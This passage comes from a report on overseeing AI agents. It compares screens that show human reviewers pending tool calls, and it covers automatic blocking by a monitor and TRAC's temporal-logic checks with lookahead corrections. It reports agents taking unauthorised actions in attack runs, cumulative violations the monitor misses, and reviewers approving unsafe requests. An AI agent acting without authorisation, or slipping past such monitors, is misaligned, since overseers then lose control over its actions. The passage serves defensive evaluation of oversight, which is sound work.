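| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
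| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen shows the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing their results measures the effect of presentation. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no effect.

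They also compared the two screens by type of violation. A *cumulative* violation is one that a reviewer can recognise only from earlier events.

| Violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the pending call | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Dependent on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The groups are small, and the last one overlaps with the others. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a dependency that passes through several files. In real work, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and reviewers who nearly always approve may stop reading carefully.

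The volunteers' screens were based on the assumption that the monitor had worked out the consequence correctly. In its own test, described earlier, the monitor detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the call and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. A reviewer who relied on the screen could easily miss the other 11 cumulative violations, because the screen might not mention the consequence.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block calls without asking anyone. They tested two small agents, each on 120 attack runs and 120 harmless ones. The number of attack runs with an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer harmless runs. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests, though they faced different cases, so the error rates are not directly comparable. Where a program can decide whether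 a call breaks the policy, asking a person instead is hard to justify.

### Tested combinations with formal rules

TRAC, a system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model only to label events and temporal logic to check their order. For the refund agent, the model might determine from the conversation whether the customer agreed, and a monitor would then check that the agreement came before the refund. TRAC uses the progression method described earlier.

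TRAC was tested on recorded runs from three simulated environments, in which agents deliver packages, cook meals or carry out science experiments. It identified violations more accurately than language-model judges in all three, and even small models used as labellers matched or outperformed much larger models used as judges. Giving a judge the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve its verdicts, so its main difficulty was reasoning about order, which the formula checks without error.

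The test favours TRAC because the reference verdicts came from TRAC's own algorithm, run on perfect labels, so only labelling mistakes could lower its score. It is also probably easier to recognise that an agent has picked up an object in a game than to decide whether a customer has agreed to a refund. The researchers also already had precise rules to work from.

CXBench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, uses both fixed rules and a language-model judge. Together they cover more of a policy than either does alone, but a false alarm from either one fails the run.

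Alamdari and colleagues also combined formal rules with prediction. At each step, their system has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, up to three steps ahead, and checks them against the formulas. If too many would break a rule, it responds in one of three ways:

- it generates five alternative outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- it adds a reminder of the threatened rule to the agent's input;
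- it takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance, based on 40 runs per setting. Unlike the Markov monitor, this system doesn't need a collection of past runs, but it calls the model several times at each step.
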